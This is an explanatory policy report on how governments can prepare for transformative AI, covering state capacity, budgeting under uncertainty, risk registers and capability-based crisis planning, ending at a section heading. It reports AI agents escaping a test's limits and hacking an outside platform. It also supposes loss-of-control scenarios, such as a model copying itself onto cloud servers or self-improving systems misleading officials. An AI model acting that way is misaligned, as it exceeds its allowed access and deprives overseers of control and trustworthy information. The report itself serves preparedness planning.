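# How governments can prepare for transformative AI: expert advice, state capacity and social change

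## What it means for a government to prepare for transformative AI

A government prepares for transformative AI by putting staff, money, legal powers, information and plans in place before AI changes the country, so that it can respond in time. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition is based on AI's effects, not on a particular technology or test score. A system could meet it by taking over most office work, speeding up science, or giving whoever controls it a decisive military advantage. The Industrial Revolution spread through Britain over generations, yet effective factory laws and public schooling still came decades after the mills. A change of that size within a few years would give governments far less time to catch up.

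*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Because this definition is based on ability, AGI might not be transformative for a while if it cost too much to run widely. AI could also be transformative without being AGI, for example if it were brilliant at research but mediocre at everything else. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the term keeps shifting to newer systems. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. It worries governments because it could shorten every other timetable, leaving a ministry only months to hire, consult and legislate when it had planned on years.

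In February 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). By autumn the best agents often finished software work that takes a skilled person a day or more. In August OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous rating on its own scale, in one of its models (Bilge, 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*). AI was by then speeding up research, and some experts thought superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could soon improve itself without human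 direction (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). However, expert timelines still differ by orders of magnitude (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*).

### Preparedness, regulation and promotion

Preparedness concerns the government itself and the society around it. Most public argument about governments and AI is instead about regulation or promotion. *Regulation* sets rules for what the companies that build or sell AI must test, what they must report and what they may not release. *Promotion* tries to get more AI built or used at home, through subsidies or drives to bring chatbots into schools and hospitals, for example. A law that makes developers report serious incidents is regulation, while preparedness includes an office that is staffed at all hours, knows which cloud company to call and has the power to order a shutdown. A country needs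 that office even if every developer at home obeys the law, because the model causing the trouble may come from abroad or have been stolen.

British officials already treat AI regulation and resilience as separate tasks, at least in public statements. The minister for AI told a parliamentary committee in September that the government was examining its regulatory framework and also "strengthening resilience across government" (Narayan, 2026). The Institute for Government, a London think tank, supports doing both because regulation may not keep pace with AI. For example, if neither software nor law can reliably catch deepfakes, people of all ages will need to learn to judge what they see.

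Comprehensive AI legislation may be years away in the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has listed what federal agencies could do in the meantime, much of it under powers they already hold. Agencies could share intelligence about foreign hackers with AI companies and test models against classified data on chemical and biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security, which already coordinates the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, could lead the planning for AI emergencies. CSET also wants companies to disclose more about their models, because a government would struggle to plan for abilities it doesn't know about. This proposal overlaps with regulation, since CSET would require disclosure by law if necessary.

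Companies also use the word, which can cause confusion. OpenAI calls its internal risk policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have equivalents under other names. Each document describes how the company intends to manage the risk of severe harm as its models improve. OpenAI's covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary. The frameworks are useful to governments because the tests behind them can give early warning. But the danger thresholds differ substantially between companies, and Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A company can also reorganise as it likes. Bilge, writing for the campaign group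 ControlAI, relays a Financial Times report that, days after the August announcement, OpenAI dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous.

Even a framework that worked perfectly would cover only part of the problem, because a company can withhold only its own model. The government is responsible for keeping hospitals open after an attack that uses someone else's model.

### State capacity and societal resilience

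*State capacity* is the staff, money, information, legal powers and organisation a government has for carrying out its decisions. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish it from a *response capability*, which is one specific thing a government must be able to do in a crisis. They write each capability as a verb with an object, such as "contain a deployed model". Capacity is how much of that ability a given government has. Two countries may both need to be able to shut down a runaway system, but only one may have the engineers, legal powers and contacts to do it.

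They offer a case that makes gaps in capacity easy to see. Suppose an unreleased frontier model copies itself from its developer's computers onto rented cloud servers. If this happened today, who would notice? Which agency would be responsible, whom would it consult, and what law would let it make the cloud provider act? Officials can work through these questions without estimating how likely the event is, and any they can't answer show where work is needed. This work is still necessary when company frameworks and new laws are in place. They probably add to it, because someone in government has to act whenever a threshold is crossed or a required report comes in.

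The same questions are a fair test of political commitments. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Few people would dispute that principle, but whether it held in an emergency would depend on whether officials knew whom to call and had the legal power to act.

A society can also break down even if its government does everything right. *Societal resilience* is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and much of it depends on hospitals, firms, local councils and families. Disaster researchers often divide it into three capacities, and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to AI. A town on a river that floods can illustrate each capacity.

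*Coping capacity* is the short-term ability to respond to a flood, limit the damage and recover, using sandbags, pumps and beds in a school hall. *Adaptive capacity* is the longer-term ability to plan for future floods and adjust to them, such as by raising the embankment or banning building on low ground. *Transformative capacity* is the ability to change the system itself so that floods matter much less, for example by moving the town centre uphill. The table gives examples of what Gandhi and colleagues suggest measuring for two AI risks.

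| Capacity | Cyberattacks that AI makes easier | Biological attacks that AI makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Coping | Teams that track and respond to incidents; quick installation of security fixes | Trained responders; stockpiles of medical countermeasures |
| Adaptive | A supply of future security specialists; software with security built in from the start | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning for health emergencies |
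| Transformative | Active cyber defence; AI that predicts threats | AI-enabled monitoring for biological threats |

Adapting and transforming are hard to separate in practice, and Gandhi and colleagues combine them in their measurements. The tension between coping and the other two matters more for policy. Coping aims to restore what was there before, while adapting and transforming may mean giving it up. A benefit system that supports people until their old jobs come back is a good way to cope with a recession, but if AI has eliminated those jobs, the same system pays people to wait for work that will not return.

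Resilience has a counterpart, *vulnerability*, which means the background conditions that make a society easier to hurt. Gandhi and colleagues would measure it partly through state capacity, using indicators such as tax revenue as a share of national output and the impartiality of public services. They would also count heavy national reliance on digital services, which governments usually advertise as an achievement. Promoting digital services can therefore work against preparedness. For example, moving every benefit claim online makes the service cheaper to run but, unless somebody keeps a fallback, easier to knock out.

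### Sudden emergencies and gradual change

Some of AI's effects will be emergencies. In late November 2026, hackers attacked Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In July, several AI agents had escaped the limits of a test at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. The chair of the science committee raised this incident with the AI minister in September, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking among other things what reporting requirements, if any, applied to such incidents.

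An emergency starts at a particular point, harms someone and has to be dealt with quickly. Governments can respond better if they can detect the problem and have an agency that knows it is responsible, legal powers already in force, and people who have practised using them. All of these have to exist long before the crisis, which RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes as a common finding across RAND's research on advanced AI. Some of the preparation has to be general because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges, nobody can foresee every incident.

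Other changes happen gradually, with no clear starting point. Hiring slows in one occupation and then in another. National income shifts from workers to owners of capital. Pupils have AI write their essays, and perhaps learn less as a result. People stop believing recordings, even genuine ones. Officials and managers pass decisions to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until it is hard to say who is in charge. A prime minister would have no reason on any single day to convene the crisis committee. Governments can prepare for these changes with statistics published often enough to show a trend, thresholds for action agreed in advance, taxes and benefits that can be scaled up or down, and schools that can change what they teach. Most of these are the responsibility of departments whose work has never been considered part of AI safety.

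A government that prepares only for AI's gradual effects, or only for sudden crises, will miss the other kind of risk. British risk planning treats AI as a chronic driver, or slow background pressure, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that it therefore leaves out the abrupt crises that AI could cause. A government can just as easily make the opposite error, since a security institute's tests of what models know about bioweapons don't measure AI's effect on wages.

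Existing institutions are also readier for some emergencies than for others. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged that governments could use several of the capabilities needed against AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks without special preparation. They found much less existing capability for dealing with a loss of control over an AI system or a seizure of power with AI's help. They had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, so the result is closer to an informed guess than to a measurement. The guess is plausible because countries already have long-established health agencies and newer cyber agencies, but none has had an agency for AI systems that escape human control.

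The two kinds of change also reinforce each other. The ministry that hackers attacked in November pays Britain's pensions and benefits. If AI moved millions more people onto benefits over a decade, the same attack would do far more damage.

### How wide the list can be

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a very broad list of things to prepare for. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. In their simple model, this would take roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort, or ten thousandfold after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Projecting current trends over the ten years after AI matches human researchers, they get an increase of at least ten billionfold. That leaves a margin for error of at least a millionfold, but it depends on trends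 continuing, and they accept that progress could slow down instead.

A century of progress would bring a century's worth of problems, and they sort these into ten groups:

- AI takeover
- highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny drones
- mechanisms that concentrate power
- mechanisms that lock in one set of values
- AI agents and digital minds
- space governance
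- competitive pressures that reward recklessness
- disruption of how people reason and decide together
- abundance
- unknown unknowns

The list includes abundance because a society can waste an opportunity as well as suffer a disaster. Many of the entries are not really about AI, just as most of the problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning about which problems can wait is more useful to officials than their full list of problems, which a finance ministry may struggle to take seriously because it extends to settling other galaxies. One objection to preparing now is that superintelligent AI can solve the remaining problems if it turns out to be safe, and that those problems hardly matter if it does not. They reply that some problems will arise before superintelligent AI can help. For example, a leader with a loyal automated police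 force could entrench himself using AI well short of superintelligence. Some opportunities also close early, since rival countries will agree to share the gains only while neither knows who will win. And officials may be unable or unwilling to use good advice from AI. By this reasoning, governments can postpone most work on nanotechnology but not work on the concentration of power.

### The tasks in order

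Even the shortened list is more than any government can take on at once. The work falls into nine tasks, in roughly this order:

1. Deciding how much to do before the evidence is complete gives the government a budget and a rule for raising or cutting it.
2. Choosing what to prepare for turns a sprawl of scenarios into a short list of response capabilities, each with a reason for its place.
3. Consulting experts produces judgements on the record, with the disagreements still visible.
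4. Building expertise inside government produces officials who can test a frontier model themselves and advise ministers on it, the position from which the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to Burnham in November.
5. Tracking social change yields early figures on jobs, incomes, schooling and trust, and ties them to *triggers*, measured thresholds that set off a specified action.
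6. Preparing work, incomes and education leaves the country with programmes that can grow quickly if the figures turn bad.
7. Informing the public and hearing from it produces citizens who know what to do in a crisis and ministers who know what those citizens will accept.
8. Testing the plans, through exercises and audits, produces a list of what failed while there is still time to fix it.
9. Leading internationally produces agreements, shared warnings and people to call in other capitals, which matter because a model built in one country can do harm in all of them.

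The order is not fixed. A government may go back and revise its hiring plans after a failed exercise, or its budget after a surprising forecast.

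## Deciding how much to do before the evidence is complete

A government has to set its first budget for AI preparedness before anyone can show how large the danger is. If it acts early, it may waste the money or write rules for a technology that never arrives, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites the dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) to explain why the company used to ask for little more than transparency laws.

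*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) collects several precedents for acting too early and for acting too late. In 1992 the US Congress regulated home taping, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. In 2024 California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but the law would have needed rewriting almost immediately, because within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. As for acting late, the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

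### Markets, precaution or capacity

One answer is to leave AI to the market. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology, argues for "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock describe as limiting government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry set voluntary standards. Past policy gives this view some support. America's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks good in hindsight, and heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably caused many deaths by prolonging air pollution from other fuels.

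But the case for leaving AI alone is much stronger if AI stays fairly ordinary. Hardly anyone who wants lighter rules for nuclear power stations also wants private citizens to be able to buy nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect transformative AI to have military uses that may matter as much as nuclear weapons do. Existing laws against sabotage and weapons offences help prosecutors after an attack, but they don't help officials find out about a dangerous model beforehand.

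The opposite answer is precaution, which means restricting AI until its developers can show it is safe. This could involve licences like those for new medicines, a pause in frontier development or a ban. The European Union uses a milder version of the principle, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against the drawbacks of not regulating. Some scholars defend a stricter version for catastrophes. They argue that human extinction would be an unlimited loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs a large but limited benefit.

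Winter and Bullock reply that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The first argument is good against a national ban but weaker against a treaty that those countries had joined. The second puts unlimited stakes on both sides, so officials must compare probabilities that nobody knows. In April 2026 they also thought that neither a treaty banning frontier development nor a moratorium on data centres had a realistic chance of becoming law soon. That still looks right for a treaty, but local politics has moved faster on data centres. In November, US voters opposed them in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

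Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a third course, which they call *radical optionality*. Governments would regulate lightly for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They would protect whistleblowers, test models themselves, help companies guard against theft, hire far more technical staff and require companies to report on their models. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, which the government later dropped, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

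Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because it would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open.

### Five assumptions

The published essay rests on four assumptions. A preview version by Winter and Bullock had five, including one about benefits that they later dropped. In short, the five are:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years.
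2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
3. Nobody knows with any confidence how it will develop or how best to govern it.
4. Because it will have military as well as civilian uses, it will eventually need some government oversight.
5. Building the capacity to govern it takes years, so waiting for certainty may leave too little time.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the ten-year possibility, but their argument doesn't require it to be likely. A government that puts the chance at one in twenty may still have good reason to spend money. Winter and Bullock accept that if progress stalls, most of the new capacity would be redundant, and taxpayers would have lost the money spent on it.

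The assumption about benefits affects how lightly to regulate more than whether to prepare. Someone who expects a catastrophe needs competent inspectors at least as much as an optimist does. The published essay still leans towards optimism because new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. That record is weak evidence about a technology that may have no close precedent. In a shorter restatement in July, Bullock (2026) concedes that people who are confident in strict regulation will find radical optionality inadequate, though he thinks they should prefer it to the status quo.

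A government can regulate the dangers it understands while it studies the others, so experts' wide disagreement about the timing of transformative AI is not a very convincing reason to put off every rule. By mid-2026, for example, the hacking ability of frontier models had been demonstrated, though the danger from AI that improves itself was still hard to judge.

Events have supported the assumption about oversight. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, issued an executive order that Amodei describes as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. But oversight doesn't always require a new institution, and an intelligence agency that already handles secrets and employs hackers might do part of the job.

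The argument for acting early depends on the assumption that preparation takes a long time. If a ministry could hire fifty good engineers, get access to every frontier model and pass a law within a month of a clear warning, it should wait for that warning before spending money, even if the other four assumptions were all true.

Winter and Bullock give good reasons to doubt that a government could move so quickly. Private pay for AI experts can be orders of magnitude above government salaries. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Agencies also need practice at sharing sensitive information before an emergency. These are reasons to expect delay, but they don't measure how long each kind of capacity takes to build, which surely varies. A treasury can release emergency money in days, while a new legal power may have to wait for an election. AI might shorten some lead times,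 for example by writing the software that tests other AI, although the same progress would bring the danger closer.

A finance ministry can therefore estimate how long each item would take to become usable after a decision, and start with the slowest. If every item turned out to be quick, the case for acting early would cover only paying for good information and keeping a reserve.

### A break-even calculation

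A simple example with invented figures shows why timing matters. Suppose preparation costs £0.7 billion and would avert £100 billion of loss if a certain crisis happened. The expected benefit is the probability of the crisis multiplied by £100 billion, so preparation pays if that probability is above 0.7%.

Few plans work perfectly, and a plan that isn't ready is worth little. Each step in the table makes the example's assumptions less optimistic.

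| Assumption | Average loss averted if the crisis happens | Preparation pays above a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation works fully and is ready in time | £100 billion | 0.7% |
| It averts only a fifth of the loss | £20 billion | 3.5% |
| It also has only a 50% chance of being ready in time | £10 billion | 7% |

Two realistic complications have raised the threshold tenfold. A minister who puts the chance of the crisis at 20% should still prefer preparing now to never preparing, because preparing now costs £0.7 billion and has an expected benefit of £2 billion.

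Waiting might be better still. Suppose that in two years the evidence will show for certain whether the crisis is coming. A government that waits spends nothing in the 80% of cases where it isn't, which saves £0.56 billion on average, but it starts late in the other 20%. If the delay cuts its chance of being ready from 50% to 40%, it loses £0.4 billion of expected benefit, so waiting is better. If the chance falls to 25%, it loses £1 billion, so starting at once is better. The two choices are equally good if the chance falls to 36%.

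Real evidence is seldom so decisive, which makes waiting less attractive. The government also has to pay to collect some of it. A team that tests frontier models helps the government prepare for a crisis and find out whether one is coming, so it belongs in the first budget. Emergency stockpiles that a supplier could deliver within weeks can probably wait.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the case for almost unlimited spending. Winter and Bullock argue that even if there is a 95% chance that a measure is a waste, a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify its cost a thousand times over. For a measure costing £0.7 billion, that would require a benefit of £14 trillion if it worked, several times Britain's annual output. The stakes of transformative AI might well be that large, but a single reporting rule or hiring scheme would affect only a small part of them. Their reasoning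 would also justify nearly every plausible measure, so it gives little help in choosing among them. Ministries run short of skilled staff and parliamentary time long before they have tried everything, so they have to choose which scenarios to prepare for.

### Too little, or too much

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that measures that only preserve options "are not enough". Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. He thinks the risks became clearer with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through hacking. He now wants government to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers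 would have to submit to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules, and a large company can afford audits more easily than a small rival, but his proposal would let the government stop Anthropic's own products. The proposal is also compatible with Winter and Bullock's framework, since they say binding regulation could become necessary once dire risks appear. They and Amodei disagree mostly about whether that time has come.

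The framework has no clear way to settle this. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met, but don't say what condition should trigger binding regulation. One reader of Bullock's article said the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. Without a threshold agreed in advance, a government can go on "keeping its options open" after it should have acted.

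Libertarians, by contrast, worry that an agency given new powers may look for reasons to use them, and Bullock says he can't promise that nobody will abuse them. Winter and Bullock reply that an uninformed government in a panic would probably regulate more harshly than an informed one. They add that most of their proposals let officials gather information rather than give orders, and they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

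These replies work better for testing and reporting than for coercive powers. Winter and Bullock say the US government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation, and for this reason they chose not to propose wider emergency powers. Another reader of Bullock's article noted that the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an independent expert staff.

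Omitting emergency powers lowers the risk of abuse but might leave officials with no legal way to shut down a runaway model. A narrow power that expires quickly unless a court or legislature renews it would probably be better than no power or a broad one.

The other worry is that state capacity will serve the established companies. They have the most staff to deal with regulators, and light rules suit them. Bullock responds that good public capacity should benefit companies as well as the public, because companies may prefer competent, targeted regulation to whatever a sudden public outcry would produce. That is plausible, but it doesn't address favouritism between companies. Exempting small developers helps if an agency can update the definition of "small" more easily than California could have amended SB 1047.

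### The American automation commission, 1964 to 1966

The United States once made plans for machines to take over most work. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) recounts that unemployment then rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and that many labour experts blamed automation. In 1964 a group of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists told President Lyndon Johnson that computers would leave a growing number of people with no place in the labour force, and they wanted a guaranteed income for everyone.

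That August, Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress and giving it a ten-year horizon. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM made and sold them, which was an honest way for an industry incumbent to handle a conflict of interest.

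*Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, 1966) rejected the most alarming forecasts. The commission found that output per hour had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% over the previous four decades. But it saw no evidence that, with adequate policies, technology would advance too fast over the next ten years for growing demand to offset its effect on employment. It attributed the level of unemployment to weak demand, though it found that technology helped determine who was out of work. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in an introduction that nobody should consider deliberately slowing technology.

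Even so, the commission recommended a great deal. It wanted government to be the employer of last resort for people who could not find work, and every family to have a minimum income. It called for fourteen years of free schooling for Americans and chances to retrain throughout their lives. It also proposed a national computer system to match people to jobs, and permanent help for families stranded in declining areas to move. Finally, it wanted a continuous study of national goals, including a body to monitor social change and forecast trends. Most of this would have been useful with or without mass automation.

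Little of what the commission proposed became law. President Kennedy had signed the programmes for retraining and depressed areas in 1961 and 1962, before the commission was set up. In 1970 the House of Representatives passed President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, a form of guaranteed income, by 243 votes to 155, but the Senate defeated it, according to Econlib (2018). The Social Security Administration's *1972 Amendments* records what remained of Nixon's welfare reform, a federal income programme for elderly, blind and disabled people. Congress later paid for some public jobs but did not create the lasting guarantee of work that the commission had wanted. Holmes (2024) notes in *Chasing policies, chasing jobs, chasing automation* that the country also did not get the forecasting system that reformers had sought for decades.

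Timing was one reason. Unemployment was about 5.0% when Johnson signed the law and 3.8% when the report came out eighteen months later. It later fell to 3.4%, and by then the country was worrying about Vietnam and inflation. Ideology mattered too. *The Ideological Boundary Condition on Great Society Employment Policy* (2018) argues that Johnson's officials preferred policies that supported the existing labour market to ones that would change it, and that Johnson repeatedly rejected his own anti-poverty office's proposals for public jobs.

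The commission's ten-year forecast was broadly right, because mass technological unemployment did not arrive. But The American Interest describes automation taking a heavy toll on industry after the 1973–74 recession, long after the public debate had ended. Wages grew more slowly for people in the middle of the labour market than for those at the top and bottom. The number of manufacturing jobs began to fall outright from 2000, although some economists attribute most of the losses to trade and outsourcing.

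This history supports the sceptics in one respect: a government that had reorganised the economy around the 1964 letter would have prepared for a jobless society that never came. It also suggests that low-cost preparations can be worthwhile even if the alarm proves false, since retraining and help with moving would have been useful in 1975. The case is a poor guide to AI that develops within a few years, because the United States had only about 16,000 computers in the mid-1960s and more than seven years passed between the report and the recession. The commission failed because politicians lost interest once unemployment fell, not because it lacked lead time. A preparedness budget that depends on public alarm may likewise be cut once the economy improves.

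## Choosing what to prepare for when forecasts disagree

Governments usually use a *risk register* to decide which disasters to prepare for. The register lists possible disasters and ranks them by expected harm, which is each disaster's likelihood multiplied by its impact. This works for river floods, because officials can estimate how often they happen from a century of water-level records. It works badly for transformative AI, because there is no past record to estimate from and experts disagree so widely that a danger's rank depends on which expert officials ask.

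### The British register

Britain's National Risk Register, last updated in July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment and contains 87 risks. For each one, the responsible department writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, meaning the worst plausible version of the event. Officials then place the scenario on a grid with five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic (UK Government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for example, has a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact.

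Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophic AI accident in the next five years at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The 10% estimate falls in the second-highest likelihood band and the 0.1% estimate in the lowest. Averaging them gives about 5%, which neither expert believes.

The register also looks only a few years ahead. Mengesha and colleagues write that the classified assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and the official guide gives five years for accidents and natural hazards. Even five years is short for a capability that takes several years to build. The astronomer Lord Rees argued in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that the government should plan perhaps 20 years ahead,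 because threats such as engineered pandemics were growing every year. The likelihood threshold probably matters less, since some forecasts put extreme AI risks far above it.

Officials treat AI as a chronic risk, so they assess it by a separate method. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), when an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the science department's AI risk register already covered it. The government has therefore considered the possibility, but in a different register from the one its emergency planners use. Departments must now explain how chronic risks make sudden ones worse. This requirement works better for AI-assisted hacking, which makes a familiar emergency more likely, than for an AI system acting on its own.

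### The influenza plan

A government can rank a danger correctly and still prepare for the wrong event. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus. People without symptoms could spread it, which the influenza preparations did not account for. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that officials had said a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people (Parallel Parliament, 2023), but about 211,000 had died by the time he spoke.

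Detailed plans can make a country worse at handling surprises. Tim Watson, a cyber security professor, told a House of Lords committee during its inquiry for *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that listing specific dangers is useful but optimising for them often damages general resilience. For example, a hospital that fills its only storeroom with influenza drugs has less room for supplies it would need in other emergencies.

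The government has since changed its approach, and its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Officials are also reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. They already prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of water or power, which also helps with AI. A hospital needs its backup generator whether a storm or an AI-assisted hacker cuts the electricity. But this preparation doesn't cover problems specific to AI, such as how to shut down a model running on several companies' servers.

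### Planning under deep uncertainty

*Deep uncertainty* means that experts cannot agree on how likely the possible outcomes are, or even on what they are. The dispute over recursive self-improvement is an example. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen once AI did all the work of AI research. The answer depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress fades as discoveries get harder to find, but if it is above 1, each advance speeds up the next.

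The central estimates of *r* they cite run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. But other data, also limited, suggest that this acceleration is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Any likelihood an official entered for it in a risk register would be a guess.

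The evidence also changes quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August.

Planners who face deep uncertainty can look for measures that would work across many futures, without first deciding which future is most likely. For example, bank regulators can test whether a bank would survive a severe recession without having to estimate how likely the recession is. In *Robust Decision Making*, a method RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, analysts test a plan against many possible futures, look for those in which it fails, and revise it. Dutch flood planners use related methods and watch for agreed signs that they should change course. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, applies similar reasoning to AI and wants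 public bodies to have rules that stay usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates.

A *no-regret measure* is worth taking whatever happens. Installing security fixes in hospital computers is close to one, because ordinary criminals attack hospitals too. Governments should use the label sparingly, because every measure takes money or staff from something else, and one that helps in every AI crisis may still be a waste if no crisis comes. The retraining that the American automation commission recommended in 1966 is easier to justify without a crisis than most AI policies would be.

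Few measures are useful in every future, so planners also look for ones that protect against the worst futures and have few drawbacks if they are never needed. For example, a government might never use a legal power to cut off a data centre, but keeping that power does little harm if the law limits it well.

### Capability-based planning, step by step

Defence planners have long used *capability-based planning*, in which they work out what they must be able to do across many scenarios before deciding what to buy. Mengesha and colleagues adapt it to AI crises. They start with four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

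The team describes each class with three yes-or-no questions, or *axes*, to avoid choosing only the scenarios that come to mind. For loss of control, the questions are whether the AI is concentrated in a few places, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun improving itself. The answers give eight possible combinations, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each one. For example, a single company's model could damage a power grid without having improved itself, or many self-improving systems could gradually mislead the officials who rely on them. If several scenarios fit a combination, the team takes the most severe.

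A list of 65 capabilities comes next. Each pairs a function, such as "contain" or "verify", with a target, such as computing power or a deployed model. Planners therefore have to be specific, and "improve AI security" would not qualify.

The team then rates each capability in each scenario, giving reasons before scores. Three of the questions, which they call *gates*, have yes-or-no answers:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
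- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could replace it?

If a capability is not applicable, the rating stops there. A capability rated "no" for deployable is more urgent, because the government has to build it in advance.

Effectiveness (E) ranges from 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis). Side effects (X), which the paper calls externalities, range from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe harm, such as harm that lasts for years or falls on people whom the crisis hardly threatened). These scales need to be separate because a shutdown can be both very effective and very damaging. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

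Timing can change a rating, so raters go through each scenario from the beginning. They stop at the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. They judge the action's effectiveness and side effects at that moment.

Finally, a *decision rule* turns the ratings into a ranking. Two of the rules have simple counting formulas, in which vertical bars mean "the number of", *s* stands for a scenario and ∧ means "and".

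The no-regret score is the number of scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects:

No-regret = |{s : A = 1 ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|

The insurance score is the number of scenarios, at least globally catastrophic, in which the capability is necessary and at least partly effective:

Insurance = |{s : N = 1 ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ S ≥ 2}|

Mengesha and colleagues base their "worst case" ranking on a stricter version of the insurance rule that counts only existential scenarios (S = 3). Other rules count only decisive capabilities, or only those whose side effects are limited to money and effort. Neither formula includes D or the price of the capability, so a high score is a reason to want a capability but doesn't by itself justify buying it.

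### A small example

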